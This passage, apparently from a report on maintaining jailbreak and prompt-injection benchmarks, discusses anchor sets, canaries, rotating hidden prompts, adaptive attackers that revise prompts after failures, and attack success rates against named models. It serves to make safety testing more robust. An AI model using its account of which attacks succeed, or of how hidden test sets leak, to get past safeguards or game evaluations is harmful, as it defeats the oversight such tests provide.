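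A rise in the success rate on the anchor prompts is easier to interpret than a fall. If the rate rises from 5% to 12% with the same judge, the new model has probably lost some resistance. If it falls from 12% to 5%, the model may be safer in general, or the developer may have trained it on those prompts or similar ones. The anchor set also can't be very small, because even with 300 prompts and a success rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3.4 points in each direction.

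Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest planting canaries, which are random strings that a model is very unlikely to guess. If a model can reproduce a canary stored with the anchor prompts, it was probably trained on that file. A canary won't show whether a developer trained the model on imitations of the prompts.

#### The rotating hidden set

The maintainer would keep another 500 prompts secret and replace 100 of them every quarter, so none stays in use for more than 15 months.

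Test prompts don't stay secret indefinitely, so they need to be replaced. Anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the prompts there, and the developer can read them. Scores also leak information, because a developer that submits many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score gradually fits it to the hidden prompts without seeing them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning. By 2024 the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The count gives a sense of how much information could have leaked, but doesn't measure how much anyone gained from it.

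MLCommons planned for this in its general safety test. *AILuminate* (2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts, 12,000 confidential prompts for official grades, and a reserve that MLCommons can rotate in. The reserve can also help detect overfitting. If a model does much better on the old confidential prompts than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, its developer has probably fitted it to the old ones.

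In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) describe a smaller scheme for prompt injections against AI agents. They keep all the test scenarios private, and for about a fifth of them, they won't tell a developer which ones its system failed. At each major release, they move that fifth into the ordinary scenarios and replace it with new ones.

Both schemes take a lot of money or work. MLCommons paid three suppliers to write its prompts. Dingeto and Leeney's team has to review and run every submission itself, so a developer waits days for a result. Public contests may supply new attacks for less money and work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* took 4,700 attacks from one such contest, and its 2025 report describes a plan to refresh a private leaderboard with attacks from later contests.

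#### The adaptive part

For the last 200 requests, an attacking model would revise its prompts after each failure, up to a fixed number of tries. The maintainer also has to use the same attacking model for each release, which Franco didn't do when testing Fable 5.1.

An adaptive attacker can both retry an attack and revise it, and a test should measure the two effects separately. Dingeto and Leeney did this with 96 scenarios, where a single attack succeeded in 55.2%. Sending the same attack up to three times raised the success rate to 68.8%, and revising it between tries raised it to 77.1%. Most of the gain came from retrying. The remaining 8.3 percentage points have a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +21, so the benefit of revision could be due to chance.

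MobileJailBench doesn't separate the effect of revising prompts from the effect of making more tries. Its baseline allowed two tries and its adaptive attacker many more, so some of the rise from 69.6% to 85.9% probably came from the extra tries. A maintainer should always report the result of making the same number of tries without revising the prompts.

#### The list of untested categories

Each release should state how many prompts the test ran in each category, when the maintainer last replaced them, and which categories had none. Outside coverage audits like the one by Iyer and colleagues can find such gaps, but the maintainer already knows where they are.

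*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* partly does this. It states its scope and discloses that it ran twelve attacks but dropped one, from the category "Content Framing & Deception", because of a limitation in the automated judge. The taxonomy has 17 leaves and each attack belongs to one, so with eleven attacks remaining, at least six leaves have no result.

Publishing a list of what the test skipped could help attackers choose a method, but a list of broad categories reveals little and is more useful to customers than to attackers. Without it, a customer who sees a good overall score has no reason to suspect that the test skipped a third of the taxonomy.

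#### Retirement and retests

Prompts that no longer work take up testing time. A maintainer could therefore retire a prompt once it had failed against current models from at least three developers in two successive releases, with several tries each time. The record and the prompt would stay in the archive.

The rule needs to cover models from several developers because an attack can fail completely on one model and work on almost every request to another. One attack that Fang and colleagues reproduced succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, 94% against GPT-5.1 and 100% against Qwen3-14B. A maintainer who tested only GPT-OSS-120B would have retired one of the strongest attacks in the collection.

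Retired families also need a retest at each release, because persuasion became effective again with Fable 5.1. The retest can be small. At the success rates Franco measured, 40 persuasive prompts would have had a 96% chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1, compared with about 16% against Fable 5. Some of the prompts should be newly written.

Retiring prompts that never work raises the average success rate even if the models stay the same. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts never work and the other 60 work 10% of the time. The average is 6% before the maintainer retires the 40 and 10% afterwards. The maintainer should calculate the average both with and without the retired prompts for the release in which they are removed.

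Few projects have worked out how to remove old prompts. Wang and colleagues' formula for a new release only adds tasks. Dingeto and Leeney write in one place that new versions never remove scenarios, and in another that major versions retire some. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) comes closer. It describes an experiment that replaces only the worst 20% or 50% of the items in existing tests. Replacing 20% at a time leaves most of the test available for comparison.

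### Comparing scores when the test keeps changing

Changing the prompts makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. MLCommons' average resilience gap fell from 19.81 points in its 2025 test to 7.57 points in version 1.0, but MLCommons had also changed the attacks, the judge and the models, so the drop doesn't show that models became more than twice as resistant. The choice of models alone could account for the difference, because the three small models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies a gap of roughly zero for the five larger ones.

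When test prompts are replaced, models' rankings change less than their scores, at least if the new prompts are made the same way. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a test by running published attacks on four small models and keeping the prompts that worked on most of them. They then built a second test from the same requests and attacks, without reusing any prompts. The two tests' rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order, so only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

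Changing how the prompts are written shifts the results more. Naphade and colleagues ran 14 models on their old and new English prompts and used the same judge for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score fell by 0.06, but Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and dropped from fourth to ninth. Two models had perfect scores both times because a filter blocked every prompt. The other 12 models form 66 pairs, and 15 of those pairs switched order, though some of those models were only a few hundredths apart.

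When the prompts change, maintainers can keep scores comparable by running recent models on both versions of the test, as in a bridge study, and using the anchor set for trends. Freezing the whole test isn't a good way to do this. If developers train on the prompts, a score from the test's third year won't mean the same thing as one from its first month, even though the two look comparable.

### Who steers the updates

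Catalogue maintainers' conflicts of interest can also affect the choice of prompts, since a developer could propose attacks that its own model already resists, and a vendor could propose ones that its product catches. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, a software company, and their paper presents both the test and a detector trained on attacks from it. In one comparison, the detector caught 99.2% of attacks, while the best of four rivals caught 9.8%. The detector may well be good, since it also caught 85% to 90% of attacks written by models that weren't used in its training. But the rivals hadn't trained on this kind of attack, and the same people chose the scenarios for all the attacks.

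Steering can also happen by accident. Dingeto and Leeney kept only the scenarios in which an attack at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 (648 of 1,731 drafts), then chose the final 215 from those. They acknowledge that this inflates the success rates and ask readers to rely on the ranking of the models instead. The ranking could also be wrong, because the selection excluded scenarios in which attacks work only on other models.

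The 50 new tasks in MobileJailBench apparently came from the failures of one model, Qwen3.5-122B. On the first run, they succeeded against that model 96% of the time and against the nine others 36% to 82% of the time. This gap may reflect bias in how the tasks were chosen, or Qwen3.5-122B may be the weakest model, since the older tasks with hidden instructions also succeeded against it most often.

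Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of bias. When they rebuilt their test without using Llama models, the success rate against a large Llama model went from 93.8% to 93.6%. Leaving out the Gemma family lowered the rates for two Gemma models by at most 1.6 points. These results suggest that accidental bias is small in a test built from several models, but they don't cover the case where someone deliberately chooses prompts to favour a product.

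Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that if an AI model writes the test prompts and has the same blind spots as the model under test, the tests won't reveal them. They recommend using a variety of models, training data and tools. As a safeguard, *ArenaBencher* (2025) draws three of six models at random to guide each update and uses all six equally often.

Random selection doesn't help if one organisation decides which models and attacks are in the pool. To address this, the maintainer could publish the selection rules before each update and have an auditor confirm that the accepted prompts were chosen by those rules. The auditor could work from the full list of candidates, since the rejected prompts would be the best evidence that someone had steered the selection.
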